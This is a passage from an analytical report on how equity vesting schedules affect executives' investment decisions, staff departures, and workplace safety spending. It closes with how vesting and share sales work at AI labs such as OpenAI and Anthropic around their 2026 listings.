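The evidence for buybacks is fairly consistent over two years and then fades. All 12 takeover estimates are negative, but only five are significant even at the 10 percent level, so the other seven could be due to chance. When companies are compared with others in their industry, the shortfalls are significant in the second and fourth years. The claim that poor returns last for four years after a takeover therefore rests more on all the estimates being negative than on any one of them.

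The loss from the buybacks themselves is modest. The average buyback was 0.41 percent of a company's shares in a month, or about $23 million at the sample's average company value of $5.5 billion. If those shares then lag the market by about 1.1 percent over three years, the remaining shareholders have overpaid by roughly $240,000.

Edmans and colleagues looked for other signs that these decisions were poor. Companies with more vesting equity tended to buy back shares after the price had risen, whereas a manager looking for a bargain would be expected to buy after a drop. They also had to write off more goodwill, the part of a takeover price that exceeds the fair value of the identifiable assets acquired. A company writes goodwill down when it concludes that the business it bought is worth less than it had thought. One standard deviation more vesting equity went with extra write-downs of 0.38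 percent of the deal's price over four years, on top of an average of about 15 percent. Write-downs don't depend on the share price in the way that returns do, so they usefully complement the evidence from returns.

### Objections to long-run returns

Whether shares did badly depends on how well they should have done. Chief executives have the most vesting equity at large companies whose shares have recently risen. Such companies may earn different returns from others for reasons unrelated to pay, so the researchers compared each company with similar ones. The buyback result holds under this comparison, but it is about a fifth smaller and no longer appears in the third year. When the researchers added up monthly returns instead of compounding them, the shortfall after takeovers lasted only one year.

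The tens of thousands of company-months also contain far less independent information than their number suggests. For example, a company that buys back shares in both March and April contributes two observations whose returns over the following year are almost identical. The researchers' standard errors allow for such repetition within a company and within a month, so it probably doesn't invalidate the results.

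Measuring vesting equity in dollars creates a subtler problem. The same number of vesting shares counts for more when the share price is high, and the main regressions compare each company with its own average over the whole period. Returns after a month when the price is near its peak for the period will tend to be below that average, even if vesting has no effect. The size of this bias is hard to judge from outside, but another of the researchers' tests, which looked at buybacks in months when vesting equity was in the top fifth, gives some indication. When they picked those months by comparing a company with itself, its shares trailed similar companies by 1.60 percent in the second year. When they compared companies with one another in the same month, which largely avoids the problem, the gap was 0.99 percent and still statistically significant. Neither version showed a clear shortfall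 in the first year.

The last objection is that investors who knew a chief executive was about to sell could discount the announcement at once, so her company's shares would not keep falling behind for two years. Edmans and colleagues reply that vesting schedules are laborious to reconstruct and that people who study executive pay mostly look at its amount. Yet in the early draft of the vesting paper, share prices rose less on good earnings at companies with more vesting equity, which suggests that investors made some allowance for it. Investors may be better at making this allowance for earnings, which they assess every quarter, than for a takeover, which a company may attempt only once in several years. If so, the later losses would be largest after the kinds of decisions that investors have the least practice in judging.

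## Evidence from ordinary staff and from private and newly listed firms

Vesting dates could slow long-term work by affecting how hard staff work or whether they leave, and the studies of chief executives measure neither. An engineer whose shares are about to vest can't postpone a research programme as a chief executive can, because she doesn't set its budget, but she affects how fast the work goes and whether anyone finishes it. If she resigns the month after her shares vest, the project may slip by half a year even though nobody decided to spend less on it.

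### Why staff equity mostly affects who stays

Suppose a company has 10 million shares and an engineer holds 5,000 of them. If months of late nights add $100,000 to the company's value, the share price rises by one cent and her shares gain $50. Economists call this the free-rider problem, because she does all the extra work but shares the benefit with every other shareholder. Most employees could likewise do little to lift the share price before a sale, even if they wanted to.

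Oyer and Schaefer (2005), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, compared the options that companies gave middle managers with the amounts that different theories would predict. They rejected the theory that companies use broad option plans to make people work harder. The grants were more consistent with companies trying to keep staff and attract people who value options.

Chen (2025), in the literature review *Employee Stock Options*, notes that free-riding is less of a problem in small companies, where colleagues notice who isn't doing their share, and in jobs such as aircraft assembly, where one person's mistake can ruin everyone's work. Kim and Ouimet, whose research Chen reviews, found that broad share plans raised productivity only at companies outside the largest quarter by number of employees.

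### Resignations after vesting

Anyone who leaves early loses unvested equity, so staff should resign less often before a vesting date and more often after it. Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018), in *The Option to Quit*, studied companies that gave a large option grant to staff in general, not only to executives. Annual turnover fell by about 2 percent of employment in the year of the grant and in each of the next two years. In the fourth year, when the options had probably vested in full, turnover rose enough to reverse 87 percent of the fall, so the options mostly delayed departures rather than preventing them. At a company with 1,000 employees, that means about 20 fewer departures a year for three years and then about 52 extra ones.

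Companies may grant options when they expect staff to stay anyway. But turnover fell only where the share price had done well since the grant, making the unvested options worth waiting for. People also stay at successful companies for other reasons, which weakens this test, though it is hard to see why those reasons would stop applying in the fourth year.

Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, used records of individual employees to measure how far resignations bunched just after vesting dates, compared with the smooth pattern expected otherwise. Option owners were 88 to 239 percent more likely to quit shortly after vesting. If 1 percent of them normally resigned each month, the rate just after vesting would be between 1.9 and 3.4 percent. The pattern appeared only among people who left by choice, and it was stronger when their unexercised options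 were worth more.

Gong and colleagues estimate that vesting delayed these departures by only three to five months. Employees who want to leave apparently wait for the next vesting date if it is close. This suggests that a vesting schedule affects when people leave more than how many leave, and that it can cause several to leave at once. According to Chen, the sample covers US-listed Chinese companies between 1999 and 2014, and staff elsewhere may behave differently.

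Senior executives also respond to vesting dates. In *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, Jochem, Ladika and Sautner studied the companies that accelerated options to avoid the new accounting charge. Acceleration brought vesting forward by 19 months on average and let a departing chief executive keep another $0.8 million of options, about a year's equity pay. When the fraction of options accelerated rose by one standard deviation, the voluntary departure rate among chief executives rose from 5 to 21.2 percent. Among a wider group of top executives, turnover rose from 8.8 to 21.3 percent.

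The increase came first at companies that had to comply in 2005 and a year later at those that had to comply in 2006. A 2015 draft of *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* also reported that outside directors, who held little unvested equity, did not become more likely to leave. The fourfold rise for chief executives is still surprisingly large, and the draft's simple comparison over time shows turnover somewhat more than doubling.

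Shares in companies that had accelerated vesting fell by 1.5 percent around the announcement that their chief executive was leaving, an average loss of $29 million. These companies also took 106 days longer to find a permanent successor than other companies that lost their chief executive. An engineer's resignation would cost far less, but her employer would also have to find someone who can take over the work.

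### Cliffs and refresh grants

An employee with a one-year cliff has a strong reason not to resign in month 11. The best data found on when employees leave come from Carta, which keeps ownership records for private companies. *Employment tenure at startups* (Walker, 2018) analysed more than 185,000 employees at over 3,600 companies. Voluntary departures levelled off towards the end of the first year and then jumped at the one-year mark, though Walker thought the jump was perhaps smaller than one might expect.

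The vesting cliff may not explain all of the rise in departures at one year. Revelio Labs' *For Employee Retention, "Workiversaries" are Key* (2022) reports a spike in departures at 12 months among workers generally, and a higher one at three months. Annual reviews or bonuses could cause people to leave after a year whether or not they hold equity. The lull just before the anniversary is better evidence for the cliff, because Revelio Labs found that departures among workers generally stayed high after the three-month peak.

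Comparing startups with and without vesting cliffs would settle the matter, but few startups lack them. Walker (2023) reports in *Fewer Than 10 Percent of Startup Employees Complete 4-Year Vesting* that more than 90 percent of employees on Carta have a four-year schedule with a one-year cliff. Many leave before they fully vest, and Walker (2024), in *Only 4 in 10 Employees Make It to Their 4-Year Vesting Date*, lists both layoffs and resignations among the reasons.

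No study found so far measures how refresh grants affect departures, but they should make the timing of departures depend less on any single vesting date. In the earlier example, the employee who gets refresh grants still has 40,000 unvested units when her original grant finishes vesting in March 2029, as many as she started with. Without refresh grants, she would have none, and that month would be the obvious time to leave.

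Companies behave as if further grants keep people. *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (2020) finds that companies cut option grants to both executives and other staff when their states adopted a legal doctrine that made moves to rivals less likely, and increased them when states rejected it. The response was strongest at companies with high R&D and rivals nearby. This shows what employers believe about retention, which could be wrong. In *The effect of stock option repricing on employee turnover*, Carter and Lynch (2004) studied companies that repriced options whose strike price was above the share price. Repricing restores part of the reason to stay, much as a new grant would, yet they found little evidence that it affected executive turnover.

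### When a resignation looks like a budget cut

Departures can also prompt more departures. *Worker Runs* (Hoffmann and Vladimirov, 2025) opens with Credit Suisse, where commentators feared that departures would snowball and seriously damage the bank's dealmaking and market position. People who joined in the same month usually share a vesting calendar, so a vesting date could set off a wave of departures, although the studies of vesting have not tested this.

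Resignations also reduce reported R&D expense. Suppose ten researchers cost a company $500,000 each a year, two resign after a vesting date, and it takes six months to replace them. R&D expense is $500,000 lower over those six months, which looks like a small cut in research even though the board didn't change the budget.

That complicates the quarterly study by Edmans and colleagues. If a company makes its annual grants to executives and staff in the same month, both groups' equity vests in the same quarter, and part of the fall in R&D could come from unfilled jobs. The timing would fit, since R&D stayed low for two more quarters and then began to recover. But most of the fall in total investment was in capital expenditure, which researchers' resignations wouldn't obviously reduce. Staff departures also wouldn't explain why the effect was larger at companies with older chief executives.

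### Staff options and patents

Chang, Fu and colleagues (2015), in *Non-executive employee stock options and corporate innovation*, found that options for staff below executive level increase innovation. They used the patents and citations of 1,394 American high-tech companies from 1998 to 2003, according to Chen. Innovative companies may be more inclined to pay in options anyway, so the researchers relied on the tendency of employers to copy the pay practices of local companies in other industries that compete for the same workers. But areas where options are common may also have better universities or more engineers, and the estimated effect of options would then be partly due to those advantages.

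Chang and colleagues think options work mainly by encouraging people to take risks. Suppose the share price is $50 and a risky project would move it to $80 or $20 with equal probability. An option with a strike price of $50 would be worth $30 or nothing at expiry, an average of $15, and without the project it would be worth nothing. A share would be worth $50 on average either way, so its owner would take on risk for no expected gain. The effect of options on innovation was indeed weaker where employees owned more stock. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Options NOT ownership equal innovation* (2016) suggests that share ownership might even reduce innovation. RSUs pay off like shares, so staff who hold them may not respond as option holders did.

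The effect was also stronger where options had longer to run before they expired. This is different from a longer vesting period, since an option may vest after three years and last for ten. A longer life gives a risky project more time to succeed, whereas a longer vesting period keeps the holder from cashing in early. The closest evidence on vesting comes from Shi, Xiao and colleagues, who studied Chinese listed companies. They concluded that options encouraged risk-taking more when the incentive period was longer and when the portion that holders could exercise grew over time. They also found that options worked better when fewer people received them, but Chang and colleagues found the opposite, so it is unclear how widely either result applies.

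Staff options can affect the research budget more directly, because holders who exercise them pay the strike price to the company. According to Chen, Babenko and colleagues estimated that listed companies put 34 percent of this money into extra investment, and that those short of cash put in 56 percent. But in a study of 205 large American companies in the late 1990s, Bens and colleagues found that companies bought back more shares and invested less in R&D and physical capital when staff exercised more options. The researchers argued that executives wanted to stop the new shares from diluting earnings per share, on which their bonuses depended.

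RSUs bring in no cash. A company that withholds some of the vesting shares for tax has to pay the tax authority in cash. When thousands of employees' units vest together, the tax bill could leave less money for research, even if no one is trying to raise the share price.

### Private companies and listed ones

If the ability to sell shares at a market price makes managers short-sighted, private companies should invest more than listed ones. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed American companies with similar private ones. The data on private companies covered about 300,000 company-years between 2001 and 2011, according to *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia* (Asker and Ljungqvist). Listed companies invested substantially less and responded less to changes in investment opportunities. An earlier version of the 2015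 paper, *Comparing the Investment Behavior of Public and Private Firms*, reports that the difference was especially large in industries where share prices are most sensitive to current earnings. Stein's model predicts this, because managers in those industries gain more from each extra dollar of profit.

Listed companies' weak response to investment opportunities is some evidence against the efficiency hypothesis. If they invested less only because shareholders had stopped them wasting money, they should still have expanded when good projects came along.

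Companies don't list at random, though. An owner may list a company when its fastest growth is over, and the company would then have invested less anyway. In a 2014 abstract reproduced in Barnold Law's *Investment* (2014), the researchers estimated that existing differences, such as a company's stage of life, explain at most a third of the gap. They also argue that unobserved differences don't account for the rest, but matching companies on recorded characteristics can't fully rule them out.

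The comparison also assumes that closely held private companies, those with few owners, face less short-term pressure. A private startup with many outside investors and hundreds of employee shareholders may sell shares every year at a price its managers care about, so it could behave more like a listed company. And because a listing changes reporting, financing and ownership at the same time, the gap in investment can't be attributed to equity sales alone.

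### Innovation after a listing

*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compares companies that filed to list on a stock exchange and completed the listing with companies that filed but withdrew and stayed private. Because weak companies may be more likely to withdraw, the paper uses movements in the NASDAQ index during the weeks when banks were gauging demand for the shares. A fall in the index makes withdrawal more likely for reasons that should have little to do with the quality of a company's research.

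After companies listed, the quality of their own inventions declined, as measured by their patents. Stanford GSB (2013) puts the decline at about 40 percent, using patent data on nearly 2,000 companies. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation* (Bernstein 2011), an early draft, put it at 50 percent. Companies that withdrew their plans to list changed little. Skilled inventors left the newly listed companies, and those who stayed became less productive.

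A falling index might also signal worse prospects for technology, which would hurt the companies that withdrew and make listed companies look better by comparison. Bernstein found listed companies worse, so this bias would not explain his result. A more serious limit is that the quality measure covers only what companies invented themselves, while newly listed companies also hired new inventors and bought inventions from outside. Their total innovation may therefore have fallen much less than 40 percent, or not at all.

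The finding on departures bears most directly on vesting. Inventors were roughly 18 percent more likely to leave after a listing and more likely to start new companies, according to a summary by Dworin. Bernstein suggested that early employees may leave because the listing brings them a windfall. Alternatively, managers newly answerable to the stock market might have chosen safer projects, and inventors who wanted bolder work might have left as a result. If the windfall mattered most, departures should cluster when lock-ups end and shares vest, whereas a change of projects could lead people to leave at any time. Comparing completed listings with withdrawn ones can't separate these explanations, because a listing brings both the money and the new shareholders.

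## Short-term pressure and spending on safety

Safety spending is probably even easier to cut unnoticed than research. Companies report R&D separately, but they include the cost of training, inspections and maintenance in general expenses. A manager who cuts safety spending may also see nothing go wrong for years.

Suppose our chief executive's company spends $2 million a year on maintenance that removes a 2 percent annual chance of an explosion. An explosion would do $200 million of damage, so the maintenance prevents $4 million of damage a year on average. If the company would have to pay for $150 million of the damage, the maintenance is worth $3 million a year to shareholders, which is more than it costs, so cancelling it is myopia. If she cancels it in January and sells shares in May, the chance of an explosion before her sale is less than 1 percent.

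Now suppose neighbours and injured workers would bear most of the damage and the company only $50 million of it. The maintenance is then worth $1 million a year to shareholders, who would gain from cancelling it even if she never sold a share. Better-timed equity pay can't fix that, because the company has too little reason to spend on safety.

### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether pressure to meet an earnings target affects workplace injuries. They did not study vesting. They used injury records that American workplaces filed with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) between 2002 and 2011. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, they matched these records to 868 parent companies and had more than 35,000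 yearly observations of individual workplaces. They left out financial companies, whose staff rarely get hurt, and companies in regulated industries.

Caskey and Ozel sorted companies by how their earnings compared with analysts' forecasts. Managers whose companies met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share are the most likely to have acted to reach it. The median workplace at those companies had 4.24 injuries a year per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at companies that missed the forecast or beat it by more. After adjusting for other differences, Caskey and Ozel found a gap of between 5 and 15 percent, and their summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), puts it at roughly 12 percent. The records cover only injuries that required time off or professional medical treatment.

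Caskey and Ozel propose that managers under pressure spend less on training and supervision and make employees work faster or longer. Output per employee was higher at the companies that just met their forecasts. But a 10 percent rise in output per employee was associated with only about 1 percent more injuries at these companies than at others, so heavier workloads probably explain a small part of the gap in injuries.

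The evidence on safety spending is indirect, because companies don't publish their safety budgets. The researchers used discretionary spending per employee instead. Among companies that just met forecasts, they found more injuries at those that had cut this spending unusually far. Discretionary spending covers many things besides safety, so the measure can't show which budgets the managers cut.

Injuries were not highest at companies that beat their forecasts by a wide margin, which counts against the explanation that a surge in orders raised both profits and the pace of work. Companies that land just on the forecast may still manage more harshly all year round.

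Even if the 12 percent gap is causal, vesting would add very little to injuries by making narrow earnings beats more common. In the quarterly vesting study, one standard deviation more vesting equity made a narrow beat at most about 0.4 percentage points more likely. Multiplying the two gives a rise in injuries of about 0.05 percent, which is too small for any study to detect. Vesting would have to affect safety in other ways to matter much.

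### Pollution, short sellers and shortage of cash

Other researchers have applied Caskey and Ozel's method to other kinds of harm or studied other sources of pressure. UCLA Anderson Review reports these results:

| Pressure on the company | Outcome | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Just meeting a forecast | Release of toxic chemicals | 15% higher |
| Just meeting a forecast | Likelihood of illegally underpaying staff | Nearly 14% higher |
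| Short sellers betting against its shares | Injury rate | 10% higher |
| Weak cash flow or more debt | Injury rate | Higher |

The toxic chemicals result is closest to the explosion example because much of the harm falls on people outside the company. A factory can switch off some pollution equipment and switch it back on later, so a manager can lower costs for just as long as needed.

Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so they make managers worry about the current price, much as an approaching sale of the managers' own shares does. But short sellers tend to choose companies they think are in trouble, and those companies may be less safe anyway.

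A shortage of cash is a different problem from myopia, since a company that cannot borrow may cut maintenance even if its chief executive plans to hold her shares for 20 years. Cohn and Wardlaw's 2016 research on cash and debt, described in UCLA Anderson Review, also found that companies lose value when their injury rates rise. Shareholders therefore seem to bear part of the cost of injuries, which is evidence against the view that managers were cutting waste, though bad management may cause both the injuries and the loss of value.

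### The one study that uses vesting

No study found so far relates vesting dates to workplace injuries, pollution, product recalls or data breaches. The nearest is a working paper on social responsibility ratings by Fu, Shen and colleagues (2024). *Horizon to Sustainability* covers 1,144 large and mid-sized American companies from 1998 to 2018. It uses the same family of ratings as Flammer and Bansal. Each company's score is its number of strengths minus its number of failings in six areas: the environment, community, diversity, employee relations, human rights, and product quality and safety. The average company had 2.5 strengths and 1.6 failings, for a score of 0.9.

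From 2002 on, the researchers measured vesting equity by year instead of by quarter. Scores were lower in years when more of the chief executive's equity vested, and a result this strong would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time if vesting had no effect. Scores were also lower when the researchers predicted, from scheduled vesting, that the executive would sell more shares. Because the data are annual, a lull in the same quarter every year can't explain the result, though it might explain part of the dip in investment.

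Fu and colleagues' main measure is the average time a chief executive's pay for the year takes to vest, with salary and bonus counted as vesting immediately. Across companies, the mean was 1.8 years. Companies scored about 0.13 points higher when this period was a year longer. Boards that plan far ahead may choose both long vesting and generous treatment of staff, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one based on scheduled vesting.

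Fu and colleagues also used the accounting deadline that Ladika and Sautner had used, with a sample of 487 companies. Their data covered only new grants, so they had to assume that companies that accelerated the vesting of old options also made new grants with short vesting periods. New pay did vest sooner in the year the rule took effect, and companies where it did had lower scores. But the rule also created a new expense that some managers may have wanted to offset. Fu and colleagues reply that this expense arrived only after the period of acceleration, when vesting periods were probably lengthening again.

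A lower score does not necessarily mean that a company became more dangerous, because the vesting result is for all six areas together, and a company can lose points on diversity or community relations without cutting its safety budget. The research on toxic chemicals is another reason for caution. Companies with better environmental ratings polluted less in general, but their releases rose more than other companies' when they narrowly met a forecast. Their managers may have judged that a good record would protect them from criticism.

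The paper uses data breaches only as a sign of risk. The link between longer-term pay and higher scores was stronger at companies that suffered a breach in the following year. Fu and colleagues suggest that executives with long horizons build up goodwill as insurance against such events, but goodwill doesn't make a company's data more secure.

Companies were also more likely to disclose charitable donations when the chief executive's equity was close to vesting. This recalls Bebchuk and Stole's argument that managers overspend on what investors can see. If that argument applies here, executives may publicise good works before a vesting date while cutting less visible spending, although the paper does not test whether executives do both.

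### Options and large shareholdings

Other studies of executives' equity and safety measure how much risk the equity rewards, or how much equity there is, rather than when it vests. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes a study of 1,916 American companies between 2000 and 2018. The study uses vega, which is how much a chief executive's stock and options gain in value when the share price becomes more volatile. An increase of one standard deviation in vega was associated with 6.7 percent more violations of labour and safety law and 5.5 percent higher penalties. The manuscript, *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct*, attributes the link to heavier workloads and lower discretionary spending, the same two channels as Caskey and Ozel. An executive can have high vega but no equity to sell for years, so the result doesn't depend on a vesting date.

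Product recalls show a similar pattern. According to Mendoza College of Business' *Throwing caution to the wind*, Wowak, Mannor and Wowak found that companies were later more likely to recall products if options made up more of the chief executive's pay. They studied makers of food, drinks and medical devices and counted recalls in the US Food and Drug Administration's weekly enforcement reports, NC State's ERM Initiative explains. Options may encourage chief executives to take risks, as they seem to do with staff, and quality checks may suffer.

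Owning more stock doesn't seem to protect customers either. *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* finds that companies whose chief executives held larger stakes recalled faulty medical devices more slowly, especially when the fault was severe. The threshold model implies the opposite, because a large shareholder loses more from lasting damage, and delay did make the eventual fall in the share price larger. Perhaps executives with large stakes find it hardest to announce news that will cost them money that day.

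### Evidence in the opposite direction

Equity can also make a workplace safer when it is held by ordinary staff, who, unlike executives, are the people who get hurt. *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* reports lower injury rates at companies that gave options to staff in general, and uses the option-expensing rule to help test whether the options caused the difference. The proposed reason is that options keep experienced people and encourage them to cooperate. The effect was stronger where workers could change jobs easily, which fits the retention argument. It was also stronger where staff had more scope to free-ride, which is surprising if each person cares only about their own shares.

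Analysts can improve safety too, even though their forecasts create the targets that managers strain to reach. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found fewer injuries at companies with more analyst coverage. Those companies invested more in safety and were more likely to put safety clauses in the chief executive's contract, and their managers talked about safety more often on earnings calls. The published version adds that the link was stronger where internal governance was weak.

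This is compatible with Caskey and Ozel's result, because a company may beat its forecast easily or narrowly however many analysts cover it. More analysts means more people who might ask about accidents, but a forecast that is just out of reach gives managers a reason to cut whatever analysts don't ask about.

### What protects safety spending

Caskey and Ozel found that the link between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker in three circumstances, including at workplaces with a large union presence. Among companies that just met forecasts, injury rates were more than 6 percent lower at these workplaces. Unions bargain over safety rules and workloads, and they also bring in OSHA, the safety regulator. In *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace Safety Enforcement*, Sojourner and Yang combined records of union elections with OSHA records going back to 1985. They found that after workers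 won union recognition, OSHA inspected the workplace more often, cited more violations and imposed higher penalties.

Insurance affects workplace safety when its price depends on claims. American states set a base premium for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured staff, and insurers adjust it for each workplace's record. If a bad year adds 10 percent, a company pays an extra $100,000 on a base premium of $1 million, or $300,000 on a base of $3 million. Injury rates at companies under earnings pressure were 4.8 percent lower in states with high base premiums.

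Pressure also had less effect at companies that did a lot of business with the government, which may refuse bids from companies with poor safety records. In all these cases the company itself pays for an injury, and sooner. Caskey and Ozel emphasise managers' attention more than money, and think managers lose sight of safety when its costs are vague and delayed.

How quickly harm becomes public also seems to matter. When companies just met a forecast, their American plants released more toxic chemicals of the kinds that plants mostly report themselves, in the middle of the following year. Emissions of sulphur dioxide, which regulators monitor in real time, did not rise. In China, the companies that emitted more sulphur dioxide under earnings pressure were owned by the central government, and local environmental officials may have little power to discipline them. *Organizational and Geographic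 Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* cites research by Johnson in which OSHA's press releases about penalties also improved compliance at other nearby workplaces in the same industry.

Staff are often the first to know that a manager has cut corners on safety. UCLA Anderson Review describes evidence that workers made more safety complaints where unemployment benefits were higher, presumably because losing a job would hurt them less. Unvested equity should discourage complaints, since an employee dismissed for complaining usually forfeits it. No study found so far tests this.

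Boards can also tie executives' pay directly to safety. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) found that companies reduced emissions and became more valuable after they tied executives' pay to social and environmental criteria. Such performance conditions could work whatever the vesting dates are, provided the board can measure the results it wants.

That proviso is hard to meet for rare disasters. About 4 in 100 employees at the companies Caskey and Ozel studied were injured each year, so insurers, unions and regulators could notice a change within a year or two. If cancelled maintenance raises the chance of an explosion from 1 percent a year to 3 percent, the plant will probably still run for 20 years without one. Over those years, its insurance claims, inspection reports and safety bonuses could look the same as if the company had never cut maintenance.

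## How equity vests and can be sold at AI labs

Whether the findings on vesting dates apply to AI labs depends on when staff come to own their equity and when they can sell it. At several leading labs, these dates have been years apart because the labs were private.

That began to change in 2026. SpaceX merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and listed on the stock market in June. Anthropic listed in November. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that OpenAI had also planned to list in 2026, but that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had delayed the listing to address safety concerns.

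| Company | Position in late November 2026 | How staff can sell |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private | Sales that the company arranges |
| Anthropic | Listed on 19 November 2026 | Two early windows, then trades scheduled in advance |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 | In stages, as SpaceX's lock-up lifts |
| Google, Meta | Listed for many years | Usually in the weeks after each earnings report |

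### Shorter cliffs at OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI used the standard 12-month cliff until April 2025, when it cut it to six months. In December 2025 it told staff that it was dropping the cliff. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) attributes these facts to the Wall Street Journal, which cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. xAI made "a similar change" in the summer of 2025, a phrase that could mean a shorter cliff or none.

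Suppose a new researcher has 40,000 units that vest quarterly over four years, and the lab dismisses her after seven months. With a 12-month cliff she leaves with nothing. With a six-month cliff or no cliff, she keeps 5,000 units. The December change would help her only if she left between the third and sixth months, when she would keep 2,500 units instead of none. On this schedule, April's cut did more for new staff than December's.

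Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that the change should encourage new employees to take risks. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) adds that OpenAI did not want them to fear losing their jobs before their first equity vested. This is close to Laux's argument for early vesting, but Laux also wanted to stop holders from selling their equity before the long-term results were known. OpenAI partly meets that condition because its staff cannot sell on a stock exchange, but the company arranges sales without waiting to see how anyone's research turns out.

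The other explanation is competition for staff. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, suggests that OpenAI would rather risk someone leaving after six months with a considerable sum than miss out on a scarce researcher. He adds that OpenAI's equity is much easier to sell than a typical startup's, which makes early vesting worth more to employees. He doubts that most startups will follow.

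### Selling while the company is private

In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back shares from current and former employees who had worked there for at least two years. According to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, each could sell up to 20 percent of their shares, with a limit of $2 million, so the limit affected anyone whose shares were worth more than $10 million. Anthropic paid the share price from its March 2025 funding round, which valued the company at $61.5 billion.

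OpenAI completed a $6.6 billion share sale in October 2025 at a valuation of about $500 billion, tportal's *AI div spreman za izlazak na burzu* reports. Anthropic's buybacks and staff share sales before it listed totaled billions of dollars but were smaller than comparable arrangements at OpenAI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026).

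Vesting dates matter little when staff can sell only during such offers. An employee whose units vested a month before the offer sells on the same day and at the same price as one whose units vested a year before it. The two-year service rule matters more, because someone who joined 23 months before the offer can sell nothing.

The price is also set differently. In Anthropic's 2025 buyback, investors had set it in a funding round, so a manager who wanted a better price would have had to impress them during the round, and beating a quarterly forecast afterwards would have made no difference. Investors in a private round can also ask about the company's plans in more detail than most buyers of listed shares can, so, in Stein's terms, they may read less into one quarter's earnings. But a lab seeking a high valuation still has reason to look as good as it can while it is raising money.

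Employees who sold early could miss large gains. Anthropic's valuation rose almost sixteenfold, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. The share price rose by less, because some of the increase was new money from investors.

### Anthropic's listing condition

Most of Anthropic's RSUs have two vesting conditions, according to NDTV Profit's account of the company's filing. The holder must complete four years' service for the whole award to vest, and the registration statement for the company's share offering must take effect. The registration took effect on 18 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began the next day, after an offering at $83 a share.

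For example, a researcher who joined in November 2024 and received 40,000 units on the usual schedule would have had 20,000 vest at once on 18 November 2026, worth $1.66 million at the offering price. The rest would vest at 2,500 a quarter until late 2028. A colleague who joined in 2026 with a one-year cliff would have received nothing that day.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that many units belonged to people with most of their service still ahead of them. If the company had listed on 30 June 2026, it would have recorded $2.9 billion of expense at once for its RSUs, with $23.7 billion left to record over a weighted average of about 2.1 years. So employees had earned roughly 11 percent of the total by cost. The percentage by number of units is probably different. Companies record each unit at its value when granted, so an old unit adds much less to the expense than a recent one, even though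 both are now worth the same. On the other hand, the expense includes work that employees had done towards their next vesting date.

Other awards did not have to wait. Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion of stock-based pay in the first half of 2026, none of it for these RSUs. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) reports 1.77 billion employee options, with an average strike price of $2.91, against 1.07 billion unvested RSUs. The article is a reposted market commentary, so its numbers need checking against the final prospectus. If they are right, staff had more equity in options than in RSUs, and at a share price of $83, an option with such a low strike price behaves almost exactly like a share.

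Anthropic will record the RSU expense in its accounts for the last quarter of 2026, which it will publish just before the largest of its early sale windows. Investors have known about the expense since the filing, but Cronqvist and colleagues found that investors lowered their valuations of companies for option costs that were already public.

### When holders can sell

Anthropic and its underwriters divided the lock-up into stages, which Financial Express lists based on the preliminary prospectus. The dates in the table are counted from 18 November 2026. After the first row, each period begins on the second full trading day after the results or on the fixed date, whichever comes first.

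| Start of period | Most shares released at the start | Most shares released later in the period |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 316 million | 1.3 billion, on four dates up to 2 February 2027 |
| Results for 2026 | 1.7 billion | 2.4 billion, on five dates |
| Results for first quarter of 2027, or 17 May 2027 | 3 billion | 1.8 billion, on four dates |
| Results for second quarter of 2027 | 562 million | 2.5 billion, on five dates |
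| Results for third quarter of 2027, or 18 November 2027 | 1.9 billion | None |

These are upper limits on what holders may sell, and many will sell less. The limits add up to about 15.5 billion shares, more than the 13.2 billion that Freedom Bunker says were outstanding after the offering, so they may include shares from options and unvested RSUs, or count some shares more than once.

Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares when it published this schedule, but it ended up selling 1.127 billion, including a small number from existing holders. The 316 million shares released on the first day of trading are therefore 28 percent of the final offering, rather than the nearly 40 percent that commentators calculated from the earlier plan. A private sale to seven technology companies, including Google and Nvidia, also shrank from 351 million shares to 313 million because the price was higher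 than Anthropic had assumed. The underwriters bought the extra 147 million shares from Anthropic itself, so these need not affect what existing holders can sell, but the final prospectus may still have changed some of the limits.

Nearly half of the shares in the table become available for sale on the second full trading day after a set of results. A sensible reason is that outside investors then know roughly what insiders know about the company's finances. But the share price will also have just responded to those results, so if the 2026 results disappoint investors, everyone who planned to sell in that window gets a lower price.

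The schedule also breaks the link between vesting dates and sales that Edmans and colleagues relied on. At Anthropic in 2027, lock-up release dates will predict sales much better than unit vesting dates.

### Trades scheduled in advance

Anthropic's staff can sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading and another 35 percent after the company's first published results, according to Mint, citing Business Insider. After that, most staff must sell through Rule 10b5-1 trading plans.

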